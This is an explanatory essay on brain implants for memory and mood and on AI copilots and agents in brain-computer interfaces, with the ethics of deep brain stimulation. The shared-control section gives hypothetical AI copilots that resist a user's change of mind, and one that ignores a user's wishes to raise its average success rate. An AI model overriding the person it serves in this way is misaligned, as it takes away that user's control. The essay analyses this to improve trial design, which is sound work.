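An implant could also work after a lesson, while the student sleeps. In *Augmenting hippocampal–prefrontal neuronal synchrony during sleep enhances memory consolidation in humans*, Geva-Sagiv, Mankin and colleagues (2023) reported better consolidation after they brought the firing of neurons in the hippocampus and the front of the brain closer together during sleep. This would appeal to students because the device would take none of their waking time. But changing sleep does not always improve memory. In *Bi-Temporal Anodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation during Slow-Wave Sleep*, 18 healthy people napped while a weak current passed through their scalps. The current increased the slow brain waves that normally accompany consolidation, yet the group as a whole remembered no more, and people whose memory had been below average before the nap remembered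 less.

Nicholas Schiff's team tried to improve attention and mental speed in six people with lasting problems after moderate to severe brain injury. They placed electrodes in the central thalamus, a hub deep in the brain that helps keep the rest of it alert. *Cellular and Molecular Mechanisms and Innovative Neurostimulation Treatments* reports that the injuries had happened 3 to 18 years earlier and that the device ran for 12 hours a day. The main measure was Part B of the Trail Making Test, in which a person joins numbers and letters in alternating order as fast as possible.

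The team had decided in advance that a 10% improvement would count as success, according to the *Proceedings of the 12th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*. *Neuromodulation to Promote Recovery Following Traumatic Brain Injury* reports improvements of about 15% to 52%. These are large effects for people who had lived with their injuries for years, but the figures compare each person with their own earlier score, so practice and expectations of improvement may account for some of the change. In June 2026, *Improved autobiographical memory with central thalamic deep brain stimulation*, by a group that includes Schiff, Choi and Levine, reported that patients' memories of their own lives also benefited.

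Schiff's results do not suggest that the same electrodes would make a healthy person think faster. The treatment was meant to reactivate circuits that had been underactive since the injury, and an uninjured brain has no such deficit to correct.

### What is known about healthy people

The participants in the hippocampal and word-list studies already had electrodes in their brains because doctors were looking for the source of their seizures. The research therefore needed no extra surgery, but the results may not hold for other people. Doctors chose the electrode positions to find seizures, and many patients had impaired memory or were taking anti-seizure drugs. The testing periods were also short. In the 2022 hippocampal study, sessions began two days after surgery and ended a day before the electrodes were removed. Nobody used these devices to learn a subject over months, so we don't know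 whether the gains would last or carry over from word lists to a chemistry course.

Most of the evidence from healthy people comes from stimulation through the skin or skull, and it is mixed. *From Correlation to Causation*, a 2025 review, lists an experiment in which magnetic pulses over the right front of the brain helped 16 healthy young people remember what they studied with full attention, but harmed their memory when they had to divide their attention. In another, 22 healthy people freely recalled fewer memories from their own lives when given magnetic pulses.

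A study of language learning had a more encouraging result. In *Non-invasive peripheral nerve stimulation selectively enhances speech category learning in adults*, Llanos, McHaney and colleagues (2020) taught 24 English speakers to tell apart the tones of Mandarin, the pitch patterns that distinguish otherwise identical syllables. During training, they stimulated the vagus nerve, which connects the brain to many of the body's organs, through the skin and too weakly for people to feel. Learners did better when the stimulation accompanied the easier tones than when it accompanied the harder ones or was absent.

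*Transcutaneous Auricular Vagus Nerve Stimulation Modulates Performance but Not Pupil Size* (McHaney, Schuerman and colleagues, 2023) reports a double-blind follow-up with 38 people. The stimulation again affected performance but did not change pupil size, which the researchers had measured to test whether the effect works through the brain chemical noradrenaline. So the effect may be real, but its cause is uncertain. Telling tones apart is also only a small part of learning Mandarin, and the learners still had to do all the training.

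### Improving learning is not loading knowledge

Hampson said that his system could "write in" a patient's own memory code. The code came from recordings of the patient's own brain, and the device stimulated patients while they were looking at each image, so the result does not show that an implant could load a language or a law degree into someone's head. Hampson described the stimulation as boosting the memory that a person still has. Roeder and colleagues leave open whether their later, fixed patterns write a memory code or only reinforce an existing one.

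Knowing French is different from holding a picture in mind for an hour. The word "chien" is linked to a sound, a spelling, a movement of the mouth, rules of grammar and everything the speaker knows about dogs. These links consist of many connections between neurons, and each connection can take part in many memories. Every French speaker formed them through different experiences, in a brain that already differed from everyone else's. French is not stored in any single place in the brain, and one person's connections could not serve as a template for another's.

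Engineers can copy what an AI model has learned by copying a file of numbers, because both copies of the model have the same structure and each number has the same role in both. Two human brains do not match neuron for neuron, so there is nothing equivalent to copy. In the 2024 study, researchers had to work out even the crude patterns for broad categories such as "animal" or "tool" separately for each patient. They point out that one person looking at a picture of a penguin on an iceberg may be interested in the penguin, and another in the ice.

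The amount of stimulation is also tiny. Those patterns lasted four seconds and used at most 16 channels, with no more than 20 pulses a second on each, for a total of at most 1,280 pulses in a brain with trillions of connections. To load French, a device would have to identify the right connections in one particular brain and change them without damaging the other memories that depend on them, and no existing device can do either.

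The closest experiment to a transfer of memory used rats. In *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus*, researchers took stimulation patterns from the brains of trained rats and delivered them to other rats doing the same task. The recipients became better at retaining information over delays they had not experienced before, which suggests that some patterns work in more than one brain. But the patterns improved how well the rats encoded information within a task, and did not give them a body of knowledge they had never acquired.

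An implant could also supply facts by fetching them from an outside AI system on request, as in case E. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) distinguish an enhancement, which changes how well a person's own mind works, from a tool such as a calculator, which does the sum for them. They note that some philosophers would challenge the distinction. It is still useful for a student, because she has access to a fetched fact only while the link works, whereas she has learned a fact that an implant helped her encode.

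### What would stay the same, and what could change

Suppose the student in case B gets an implant that works as well in her as in the patients. She still has to study, since the device can only help with what she reads or hears. It may help her remember a proof she does not understand without helping her understand it.

She probably couldn't keep more things in mind at once, either. Hampson and colleagues describe one of their gains as an improvement in "short-term/working memory", but their patients had to remember only a single image over a short delay. The test did not measure how many things they could hold in mind at once, which limits people when they do long sums in their heads. The memory studies also did not show that patients reasoned faster.

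The gap between her and an AI system would hardly change. Even if a 15% gain in recall carried over fully to memorising binary digits, which is doubtful, her rate would only rise from about five bits a second to just under six. Kurzweil and Musk hope for a far larger increase, which would differ from better encoding in kind as well as size.

Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, reaches a similar conclusion about much more powerful interfaces. He assumes that a decision is the user's own only if the crucial steps happen in her brain. In his model, an outside machine can grow without limit, but the brain can handle only a limited amount of what the machine sends it, so the AI eventually outgrows what the user can genuinely agree to. The model contains no measurements and depends heavily on his initial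 assumption, but that assumption is reasonable for anyone who wants to keep up with AI and still make her own choices.

An implant could change what she remembers more than how much she remembers. Roeder and colleagues hope that a future device could favour memories that are especially valuable or urgent, such as a child's name or whether the stove is still on. In the word-list study, the software chose which words to support by estimating which ones the patient was about to forget. That is harmless for a list of nouns, but in ordinary life a rule that decides which memories to strengthen would also help decide what a person later knows about her own past. She might want a say in that rule, including the right to let some memories fade.

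Fairness is a smaller problem for now, because one extra word every few lists is too small a gain to decide many careers. A large and reliable gain would give students with the implant an advantage in any exam that rewards memory, and those without it might feel they had to have surgery to compete. Erler and Müller think civilians are unlikely to face this pressure in the foreseeable future. They are more worried about soldiers, who are expected to follow orders.

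### Would the surgery be worth it?

Putting electrodes into the brain can cause scarring, bleeding, infection and brain damage. The epilepsy patients had medical reasons to accept those risks, and the memory tests added little surgical risk. A healthy student would be taking on all of the risk just to improve memory. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of serious harm would be too high for a gain of half a word per 12-word list, since the student could write all 12 words in a notebook.

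The comparison is different for someone who is losing her memory. Hampson hopes eventually to help people remember things like where they live or what their grandchildren look like. A patient might reasonably accept a dangerous operation for that. Nobody has yet shown that an implant can do it, but the larger gains in people with impaired memory give some reason to pursue it. *Neuromodulation to Promote Recovery Following Traumatic Brain Injury* predicts that, even after brain injury, deep brain stimulation will suit only select patients who have a good chance of recovering mental function.

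A healthy person would need much better evidence than a patient to justify getting an implant. The gain would have to be large, last for years and show up in her actual studying. It would also have to exceed what she could get from more practice, better sleep or a device outside the skull. If stimulation through the skin can be made reliable, there may be little reason to operate on healthy learners.

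## What an implant for emotional regulation would and would not change

The mood implant in case C can change how strongly a person feels things and how much energy she has, but not what has happened to her or whom she loves. Doctors have tested such implants in people with serious illness, mostly severe depression, and the results range from lasting recovery to no measurable benefit. Electrodes in other parts of the brain have also made a few patients euphoric, manic or aggressive, so the effects depend greatly on which part is stimulated.

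### How a device follows a mood

Most deep brain stimulation is open-loop, with settings that stay the same between clinic visits. A closed-loop device for mood needs a brain signal that shows when the patient is getting worse. Researchers set one up in four steps:

1. They record brain activity while the patient rates her mood many times over several days, and software looks for a signal that rises and falls with the ratings.
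2. They choose a threshold that separates her bad periods from her better ones.
3. They program the implant to deliver a short burst of current whenever the signal crosses the threshold.
4. They compare the bursts with her later ratings, and change the threshold, the current or the electrode if the two do not match.

In Parkinson's disease, finding a signal to guide an implant is fairly easy. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, a review from August 2026, explains that a rhythm of 13 to 30 cycles a second in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain, tracks patients' movement problems. Researchers have tried closed-loop devices in 68 people with the disease, according to *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease*. Depression has no such common signal. *The Targets of Deep Brain Stimulation in the Treatment of Treatment‐Resistant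 Depression* notes that the signals can differ greatly between patients, so researchers have to map each brain separately.

### Trials with fixed settings

The largest controlled trial of open-loop stimulation for depression failed. *Subcallosal cingulate deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* (Holtzheimer et al., 2017) reported on 90 people whose depression had outlasted at least four treatments. Surgeons put electrodes next to the subcallosal cingulate, a small area low in the front of the brain that becomes active when people think of something sad. A computer assigned 60 patients to stimulation and 30 to a sham treatment, in which the implant stayed off for six months. Neither the patients nor the people rating their symptoms knew who was in which group.

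A patient counted as responding if her depression score, averaged over months four to six, had fallen by at least 40% and her general functioning had not worsened. Twelve of the 60 patients with stimulation responded (20%), and so did five of the 30 without it (17%). The researchers had planned for 201 participants but stopped about halfway because a check of early results suggested the trial was very unlikely to succeed. Seven patients had serious complications from the device or the surgery.

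Another controlled trial targeted the ventral capsule and ventral striatum, neighbouring areas in the brain's reward circuits. It followed 30 patients for 16 weeks and again found no significant difference from sham stimulation, according to *A randomized sham controlled trial of deep brain stimulation*. *Neuromodulation for treatment-resistant depression* reports that 53% of patients in earlier studies of the same target had responded after a year, but those studies had no control group.

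Supporters still have some reason for optimism. *Symptom specific deep brain stimulation for depression* (Figee, Riva Posse and Mayberg, 2025) cites an analysis of 275 patients with severe depression, half of whom responded in the long term. Many had been ill for years, so few were likely to recover on their own. But the patients knew their devices were on, and some people in the sham group of the 2017 trial improved without any current.

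Widge, Malone and Dougherty (2018), in *Closing the Loop on Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression*, argue that the early trials failed because they did not direct the current to produce a measurable response in the brain. The 2017 trial fits this description, since doctors could raise the current only in set steps and could not change it after ten weeks. The explanation is plausible, but researchers proposed it after seeing the results, so it needs support from a successful controlled trial.

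### A closed loop in one patient

Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues (2021), in *Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression*, treated a 36-year-old woman who had been severely depressed since childhood. For ten days she had ten temporary electrodes in her brain and repeatedly rated her mood. When her symptoms were bad, there was more fast "gamma" activity in her amygdala, an area involved in fear and other emotions. This signal alone could distinguish her bad periods from her better ones with 77% accuracy.

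According to UCSF's *Personalized Brain Stimulation Alleviates Severe Depression Symptoms* (2021), the team also stimulated other sites in her brain. Some reduced her anxiety, while others gave her energy or restored her pleasure in everyday things, and the benefit depended on how she felt at the time. The best results came from the right ventral capsule and ventral striatum, the region where stimulation had failed in the 30-patient trial.

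Surgeons then implanted a device already used for epilepsy, with one lead in the amygdala to record and another in the reward region to stimulate. When gamma activity crossed the threshold, the device delivered six seconds of current, too weak for her to feel. It detected the signal about 468 times a day, mostly in the daytime. The researchers limited it to 300 bursts a day, or half an hour of current, so that evening stimulation would not disturb her sleep. With that limit, more than a third of the detections would bring no stimulation.

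Her depression score fell from 33 to 14 within 12 days, and several months later it was below 10, which counts as remission. Scangos and colleagues estimated that patients like her have about a 3.5% chance of remission within a year under ordinary treatment.

The result comes from a single patient, though, and the clinicians who assessed her sometimes knew what stimulation she was getting. The number of detections each day rose and fell with her symptoms. But the team did not compare the closed loop with the same half-hour of current at fixed times, so the study cannot show whether the timing helped or whether stimulating the right place was enough.

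The same group is now testing this in a trial described in *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues*, from December 2025. Patients receive closed-loop stimulation in one period and fixed, intermittent stimulation in another, without knowing which is which. The trial was still inviting people to be screened in September 2026, according to UCSF's *Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Major Depression (PReSiDio)*. Evidence on closed-loop stimulation in psychiatry is limited. *Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders*, an overview from January 2025, found only five studies, none with more than five participants.

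### Newer results

*Cingulate dynamics track depression recovery with deep brain stimulation* (Alagapan, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reported a signal near the subcallosal cingulate that follows a patient's recovery. According to *Proceedings of the Ninth Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank*, stimulation there lifts negative mood quickly, and the other symptoms then improve over weeks or months. A signal of recovery could therefore help a doctor decide whether to change the settings at the next visit, but it would be less suitable for triggering a burst of current in the next few seconds.

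In November 2025, Linbin Wang and colleagues in Shanghai published results from 26 patients with treatment-resistant depression, whose electrodes reached both the nucleus accumbens, part of the reward system, and a nearby area linked to anxiety. Half of them responded and 35% went into remission, according to HealthDay's *Deep Brain Stimulation Yields Improvements in Refractory Depression* (2025). Those figures come from a phase in which everyone knew the device was on, and Neuroscience News noted that the blinded results were still to come.

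One implant for depression stays outside the brain and stimulates the vagus nerve in the neck. In a trial with 493 participants, half of the devices stayed off for the first year. In January 2026 the researchers reported on 214 patients whose devices had been on from the start. About 69% had improved meaningfully on at least one measure after a year, and over 80% of those kept the benefit for a second year, according to ScienceAlert's *Vagus Nerve Stimulation Improves Severe Depression by 70%, Major US Trial Finds*. HealthDay's *Lasting Benefit Seen for Vagus Nerve Stimulation in Treatment-Resistant Depression* (2026) notes that the second year had no comparison group and that the device's maker paid for the study.

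When Figee and colleagues wrote in July 2025, no regulator had approved deep brain stimulation for depression, though large trials were under way in the United States and Europe. The patients in all of these studies were very ill, so the results give little idea of what an implant would do for someone with ordinary moods.

### When the detector is wrong

A closed-loop device can make many mistakes even with a good detector. Suppose the target state, a slide into low mood, is present 10% of the time. The detector has 90% sensitivity, so it detects 90% of the moments when the state is present. It also has 90% specificity, so it gives no signal in 90% of the moments when the state is absent.

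In an example with 1,000 moments, the low mood is present in 100, and the device stimulates in 90 of those. It also wrongly stimulates in 10% of the other 900, which is another 90. So half of all the stimulation comes when there is nothing to treat.

The share of bursts that are mistakes depends heavily on how common the target state is. It is one in ten if the state is present half the time, but more than nine in ten if the state is present 1% of the time. A detector that works well in a severely depressed patient could therefore trigger mostly mistaken bursts in a healthy person who has an occasional bad day. As treatment succeeds and the patient recovers, a larger share of the remaining bursts will also be false alarms.

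Real detectors may be less accurate than this one. If the amygdala signal's 77% accuracy applied equally to good and bad periods, and bad periods made up 10% of the time, nearly three in four bursts would be mistakes. Her bad periods were presumably much more common than that before treatment. Counting detections over ten minutes predicted her state with 87% accuracy, but waiting that long would make a device slower to react.

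Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real episodes. With 70% sensitivity and 98% specificity, only about a fifth of the bursts in the first example would be mistakes, but the device would miss 30 of the 100 low moments. Whether this is better depends on how much harm each mistake does. Six seconds of current that the patient cannot feel may do very little harm, but noticeably lifting her mood when she is already happy could do more.

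Recovery can also look like a relapse. Crowell, Garlow and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing the therapeutic response to deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression*, found that patients' mood reactivity changes early in treatment and that their self-ratings predictably worsen for a while before the benefit stabilizes. A device that increased the current at every dip might interfere with a normal stage of recovery.

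### Ordinary grief and justified anger

Suppose a healthy woman has the implant and her father dies. One of the scales that Scangos's team used covers sadness, guilt, apathy, fatigue, anxiety and lack of energy, and she could score high on all six while grieving. A detector trained on such ratings might trigger stimulation all week and still count as accurate, because her brain activity would resemble the activity it was trained to find. More electrodes would not solve this problem, because the signal shows her mood but not its cause.

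She might welcome some relief, especially if she cannot sleep or look after her children. But she may also want to feel the loss, and would be troubled to discover that a device in her chest or skull had kept her calm through the funeral. It matters that she could not feel the bursts, because she would not have known she was being calmed, as she would if she had taken a sedative beforehand.

An implant that calms anger could leave a person's beliefs intact and still change what she does about them. For example, a nurse might learn that her hospital is hiding fatal mistakes. If her implant detected agitation and calmed her each time she thought about it, she would still believe that the hospital was doing wrong, but she might no longer feel strongly enough to risk her job by reporting it. Nobody has built such a device, and the example assumes that anger produces a signal an implant could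 use.

A pause button would help in both cases, if the user noticed in time that she needed it. A device that recorded its bursts and showed them to her each evening would help more, because she could compare them with what had happened that day.

### The patient who asked to be happier

In some patients, brain stimulation has separated mood from the judgement of what is good for them. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract from a book by Lone Frank, describes a 33-year-old German man who had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and severe anxiety. When he came to a hospital in Tübingen for a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried different voltages and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety from 1 to 10.

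| Voltage | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | Near normal | Near normal |
| 4 | 10 | None |
| 5 | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

They agreed on 3 volts. The next day the man felt fine, but he asked Synofzik to turn the voltage up so he could be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused and told him a person should leave room for natural changes of mood. The man accepted this, came to a few more check-ups and then disappeared.

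In "How Happy Is Too Happy?", a 2012 paper on the case, Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins compared the implant to a heart pacemaker, which patients do not set for themselves. Frank objects that few people understand their heartbeat, while everyone is an expert on their own mood. She is right that the comparison is weak. The man also made his request at a setting that left him feeling close to normal, so nobody could dismiss it as the product of mania.

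The three doctors objected that raising a person's happiness this way was expensive and had not been shown to be beneficial, though they did not think it was necessarily wrong. The man's ratings support their caution, since most of his anxiety came back at one volt above the setting he liked best. A case from 1986 also supports it. An American woman had an electrode in her thalamus for chronic pain and could control the current herself. She found the stimulation erotic and spent whole days on it. For two years she neglected her family and hygiene, and she developed a sore on the finger she used to adjust the device.

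Refusing to leave the man at 4 volts therefore seems reasonable. Trying a setting between 3 and 4 volts for a few weeks, with regular check-ups, might have shown whether he or his doctor was right.

### The patient who chose mania

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old Dutch man who received electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus for advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years later the stimulation made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts, and a mood-stabilising drug did not help. When doctors turned the stimulation down, his judgement came back, but he could no longer get out of bed, so he had to choose between mania and being bedridden.

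No setting in between gave the patient both a clear mind and the ability to move. He could live in a nursing home with a clear mind, or in a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself. The doctors asked him to choose while the stimulation was off, when they considered him competent to decide. He chose the ward, so they had him legally committed there.

The man's judgement was sound when he chose to live in a state that would impair it. His doctors could respect that decision because they could ask him when the device was not affecting him. If they had asked him only during the mania, his answer would have been much harder to trust. Schermer (2011), in *Ethical issues in deep brain stimulation*, mentions manic patients who refuse to have their settings changed because they do not realise that anything is wrong. She thinks doctors may step in when such a patient is causing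 serious harm, partly because lowering the current can make him competent again. She also says dilemmas as dramatic as the Dutch one seem rare.

Anyone considering a mood implant could learn from this case and agree in advance, while thinking clearly, on what the device should do if their judgement changes. Who may then legally alter the settings is a separate question.

Stimulation can also affect impulse control without causing full mania. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* describes a 64-year-old man who attacked hospital staff and his family two days after surgery on the subthalamic nucleus, and tried to steal electric wires and bath towels. His aggression rose and fell with the strength of the current. But Scherrer, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Impulsivity and Compulsivity After Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson’s Disease*, found that in most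 studies fewer patients had impulse-control disorders after surgery than before. Patients often take less dopamine medication after the operation, which may explain part of the improvement. Experiments that compare the same patients with the device on and off give mixed results.

### Does stimulation change personality?

Reports like these have led some ethicists to worry that deep brain stimulation turns people into someone else. Schermer's review gives rates of 2% to 28% for mania or its milder form, 2% for aggression and 1.5% to 25% for depression. The ranges are so wide because the studies covered different diseases, brain targets and patients. *Mental Side Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) for Movement Disorders* (Cyron, 2016) notes that large studies at experienced centres tend to find less severe effects.

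Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen think the worry goes far beyond the evidence. In "Deflating the 'DBS Causes Personality Changes' Bubble", they found very little solid evidence in the literature that deep brain stimulation (DBS) changes personality. UCSF Decision Lab's *Personality changes in deep brain stimulation* (2018) describes a discussion of their article. The participants noted that good evidence was scarce across more than 1,500 papers and warned against generalising, because the papers dealt with different uses of the technique.

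The evidence is thin, which makes it hard either to establish personality change or to rule it out. Researchers testing a treatment for depression measure depression. The 2017 trial screened patients for certain personality disorders before surgery, but its monthly measurements did not include personality. A change that a patient's husband would notice could easily be missing from the data. Even so, Gilbert and his colleagues were right to say that a few striking cases are a poor guide to what usually happens.

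Part of the disagreement is about what "identity" means. Schermer separates numerical identity, which is whether someone is literally the same person, from narrative identity, which is a person's answer to "Who am I?" and includes their values, roles, habits and life story. Stimulation has not erased anyone's memories and replaced them with another person's, so Schermer thinks the real issue is narrative identity.

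The philosopher Marya Schechtman argues that fast changes can interrupt the "narrative flow of life". A person who recovers from depression over several years of therapy can see how each change led to the next. Someone who feels different an hour after a doctor adjusts her implant may struggle to fit the change into her own story, even if she likes it. On this view, an implant that altered mood gradually would be less disruptive than one that did so overnight.

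Françoise Baylis also understands identity as a story that other people help to shape. She rejects the claim that stimulation itself threatens identity, since people's stories always change, and thinks the more serious question is whether the person can still act as the author of her own life. Felicitas Kraemer concentrates on authenticity, the feeling of being oneself, and its opposite, alienation. She uses the Dutch man's case to show that authenticity and autonomy can conflict, since a patient can feel most like himself when he is least able to govern his own actions.

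A person can also feel more authentic with an implant than without it. The woman with the closed-loop device said that it let her return to "my best self", according to the Brain & Behavior Research Foundation's *Positive Preliminary Results in Highly Personalized Deep-Brain Stimulation Therapy for Treatment-Resistant Depression*. She recognised that self as hers, although she had been depressed since childhood and may have had very little experience of it before the operation.

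Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) conclude in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* that what matters is whether patients find the changes disruptive or liberating. This test works well for the woman with depression but badly for mania, which can feel liberating while it ruins someone's finances. A better test would be to ask patients at several stimulation settings, including a low one, and also ask the people who live with them.

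### Where the current goes

The devices in these cases had broadly similar hardware, with a battery and thin leads carrying a few metal contacts. Yet stimulation eased depression in one part of the brain, caused euphoria in another and brought on mania in a third. For a buyer, which circuit an implant stimulates therefore matters more than whether it has a better electrode.

Tiny differences in where the current is applied can matter. Frank describes the first operation in which Helen Mayberg and the surgeon Andres Lozano stimulated the subcallosal cingulate for depression, in May 2003. At the lowest contact, 9 volts had no effect. At the next one, half a millimetre higher, the patient felt a sudden great calm at 6 volts, and compared it to seeing the first shoots of spring. The feeling went away as soon as they turned the current off.

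Mayberg thinks depression is an active mental pain, and that stimulating this area stops it. She says she brings patients "from minus 10 to 0". Thomas Schlaepfer, who stimulates the reward system, believes the central problem is an inability to feel pleasure. Mayberg fears stimulating reward will leave patients demanding more and more current. Schlaepfer replies that he has never seen even mild mania in patients stimulated in the medial forebrain bundle, the tract of reward-system fibres he prefers to target.

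The two targets have different risks for a healthy user. An implant that removes mental pain might do almost nothing for someone who has none. *Subcallosal cingulate deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant unipolar and bipolar depression* (2012) reported no manic episodes in its trial of the cingulate target. An implant that adds pleasure could do more for a healthy user, but would also give her more reason to keep turning it up.

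Researchers are still working out which fibres matter. A study from October 2026 linked lasting recovery to stimulating three pathways near the cingulate. Patients who had not responded after two years tended to have electrodes that missed one of these pathways on the left side. UA.News' *DBS improvement linked to three brain pathways* adds that nobody tested whether moving the electrodes would have helped those patients. If it would have, electrodes placed a few millimetres off target may partly explain why the 2017 trial failed.

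An implant can shift a person's usual mood, strengthen or weaken her emotions and give her energy, but it can also weaken her self-control if it has the wrong target. It cannot supply the things her emotions are about. One of Mayberg's patients, who had once had a drinking problem, went home after surgery and waited for the electrodes to make her feel drunk or euphoric. Mayberg had to tell her that there was nothing to wait for, since the illness had eased and what she did with her life was up to her.

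Improving a patient's mood does not repair their marriage either. Schermer notes that many patients have trouble with their partners, their work or their view of themselves even after successful stimulation, because their families had adapted to the illness. A husband who has cared for his wife for ten years may not know what to do when she no longer needs him, and the couple will have to work that out without the device.

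## Who is deciding when AI works inside the loop

A mood implant can influence a person's decision by changing how she feels about her options. AI software in a brain-computer interface can also intervene after she forms an intention but before a machine acts on it. Such software already completes people's sentences, steers their cursors and carries out tasks on their computers. Users usually get more done with its help, but they contribute less of the result themselves.

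### Words the user did not write

The language model in the Davis speech system can replace an unusual phrase with a more common one, but the man using it already has a sentence in mind and can correct the text. A newer decoder from the same team, described by Scientific American, uses his implant to speak his words within 10 milliseconds of the brain activity behind them, and conveys his tone and emphasis. That is too fast for anyone to stop a word, but ordinary speakers can't take back a word either, and we still hold them responsible for it. The chance to check matters more when the software adds content of its own.

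Bradford Smith, the third person to receive a Neuralink implant, has used software that does this. He has ALS and cannot speak, so he types by moving a cursor with his implant. In 2025 he invited questions on X, Musk's social network, and had Grok expand his text into full answers. Tangermann noticed in *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies* that one answer contained several em dashes, which chatbots often use. "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft," Smith told MIT Technology Review.

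Smith also has an app that listens to conversations, uses Grok to suggest replies, and can speak them in a clone of his old voice. When a friend wanted a gift for a girlfriend who loves horses, Smith chose the app's suggestion of a bouquet of carrots. In Fox News' *Brain implant enables ALS patient to communicate using AI*, he said the app is not perfect but "keeps me in the conversation". Without it, he might often have to stay silent while he typed.

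If the app offers four replies, choosing one takes two bits. A 20-word reply contains roughly 120 bits, at one bit per character, so Grok supplies nearly all of the wording. But bits are a poor measure of who decides. Someone who says yes to a marriage proposal supplies one bit, but the decision is entirely hers. Who decides depends more on whether Smith's options include something he would have wanted to say, and whether he has time to reject them all and type his own.

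### Copilots for a cursor and a robot arm

An AI copilot helps steer a movement that the user has started. Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested one in 2025 with a cap that records brain activity through the scalp. According to UCLA Samueli Newsroom's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), three of the participants had no motor impairments and the fourth was a man paralysed from the waist down. A decoder turned their brain signals into movements of a cursor or a robotic arm. The copilot used those movements and camera images to infer what each person was trying to do.

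In one task, participants had to move the cursor to eight targets and hold it on each for at least half a second. In the other, they had to use the arm to move four blocks to set positions on a table. All four participants were significantly faster with the copilot. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a 2026 review, reports that the participants without impairments reached targets at 2.1 times their unaided rate, and the paralysed man at 3.9 times his. Using the copilot, he moved the blocks in about six and a half minutes, with a 93% success rate. He could not complete the task without it.

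In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer not involved in the study, pointed out that it included only one patient and did not use everyday tasks. He also thought the copilot helped without taking control from the user. The success rates alone cannot establish this, because the researchers set the goals. A trial counted as a success if the cursor reached the right target, even if the copilot did most of the steering. The tasks gave participants no reason to want something the copilot would not predict.

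### How success can rise as control falls

A simple formula describes one way of sharing control:

output = (1 - a) × human command + a × AI command

Here *a* is the AI system's share of control. At 0 the user steers alone, and at 1 the AI system does. Suppose they give equally strong commands, the user toward a glass at 0 degrees and the AI system toward a cup at 90 degrees. If *a* is 0.5, the arm moves at 45 degrees, which neither chose, and may end up over the empty table between the glass and the cup. If *a* is 0.8, the arm moves at about 76 degrees, because the AI system's command counts four times as much as the user's.

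The formula also shows why a copilot can improve results. Suppose the user and the copilot are both aiming for the glass, but the decoder misreads the user's command by 40 degrees. With *a* at 0.8, the arm moves only about 8 degrees off course. But the formula treats a mistake and a change of mind the same. If the user decides to reach for the salt, 40 degrees to one side, the arm again turns only about 8 degrees. A more advanced copilot might detect that she keeps pushing in the new direction and reduce its own share, but she would first have to struggle against it.

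Average success rates can hide this loss of control. Suppose a woman wants water with nine dinners out of ten and wine with the tenth, and a decoder without AI help identifies either choice correctly 70% of the time. An AI system that ignored her and always fetched water would be right 90% of the time, but on the evenings she wanted wine, her success rate would fall from 70% to zero. A better trial would let participants pick their own targets, including unlikely ones, and report results for the unlikely targets separately.

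Users seem to care whether they or the AI decides. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* notes that highly automated systems can outperform direct control by the brain, but that users preferred to have more control. Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, warn that heavy automation makes people feel less empowered. Their robots for a shared kitchen offer three levels of help, from assisted steering to full automation. *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities*, an editorial that discusses their work, says more automation can greatly reduce users' effort without making the robots less accurate.

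The machine can do more of the work while the user still makes the important decisions. In *Shared Control of Bimanual Robotic Limbs With a Brain-Machine Interface for Self-Feeding*, the user chooses which food to eat and how big a piece to cut, and two robot arms do the rest. The user probably cares more about those choices than about the angle of the fork. Few people would object to a wheelchair that stops at the top of a staircase. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control*, shared control has mainly been used for emergency stopping, avoiding obstacles and partly automatic navigation.

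Without a copilot, many paralysed people depend on a caregiver, who can also misjudge what they want. One of the copilot's developers said in the University of Illinois' *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* (2025) that such a system could let people do daily tasks that now require constant help. A patient could gain independence from other people even as the copilot made more of the small decisions.

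### Handing the task to an agent

Using an AI agent leaves even more decisions to the software. In Neuralink's October 2026 demonstration, the participant imagined speaking an instruction, and Grok took control of the computer's operating system to carry it out, according to *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли*. If someone asks such an agent to order dinner, it may have to choose the restaurant, the dishes and how much to spend.

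The Polish technology site CHIP stresses that the new features were prototypes tested with one participant. Neuralink has not published detailed figures on how fast they are, how accurately they recognise commands or how reliably the link to Grok works, so outsiders can't tell how often the agent did what the participant meant.

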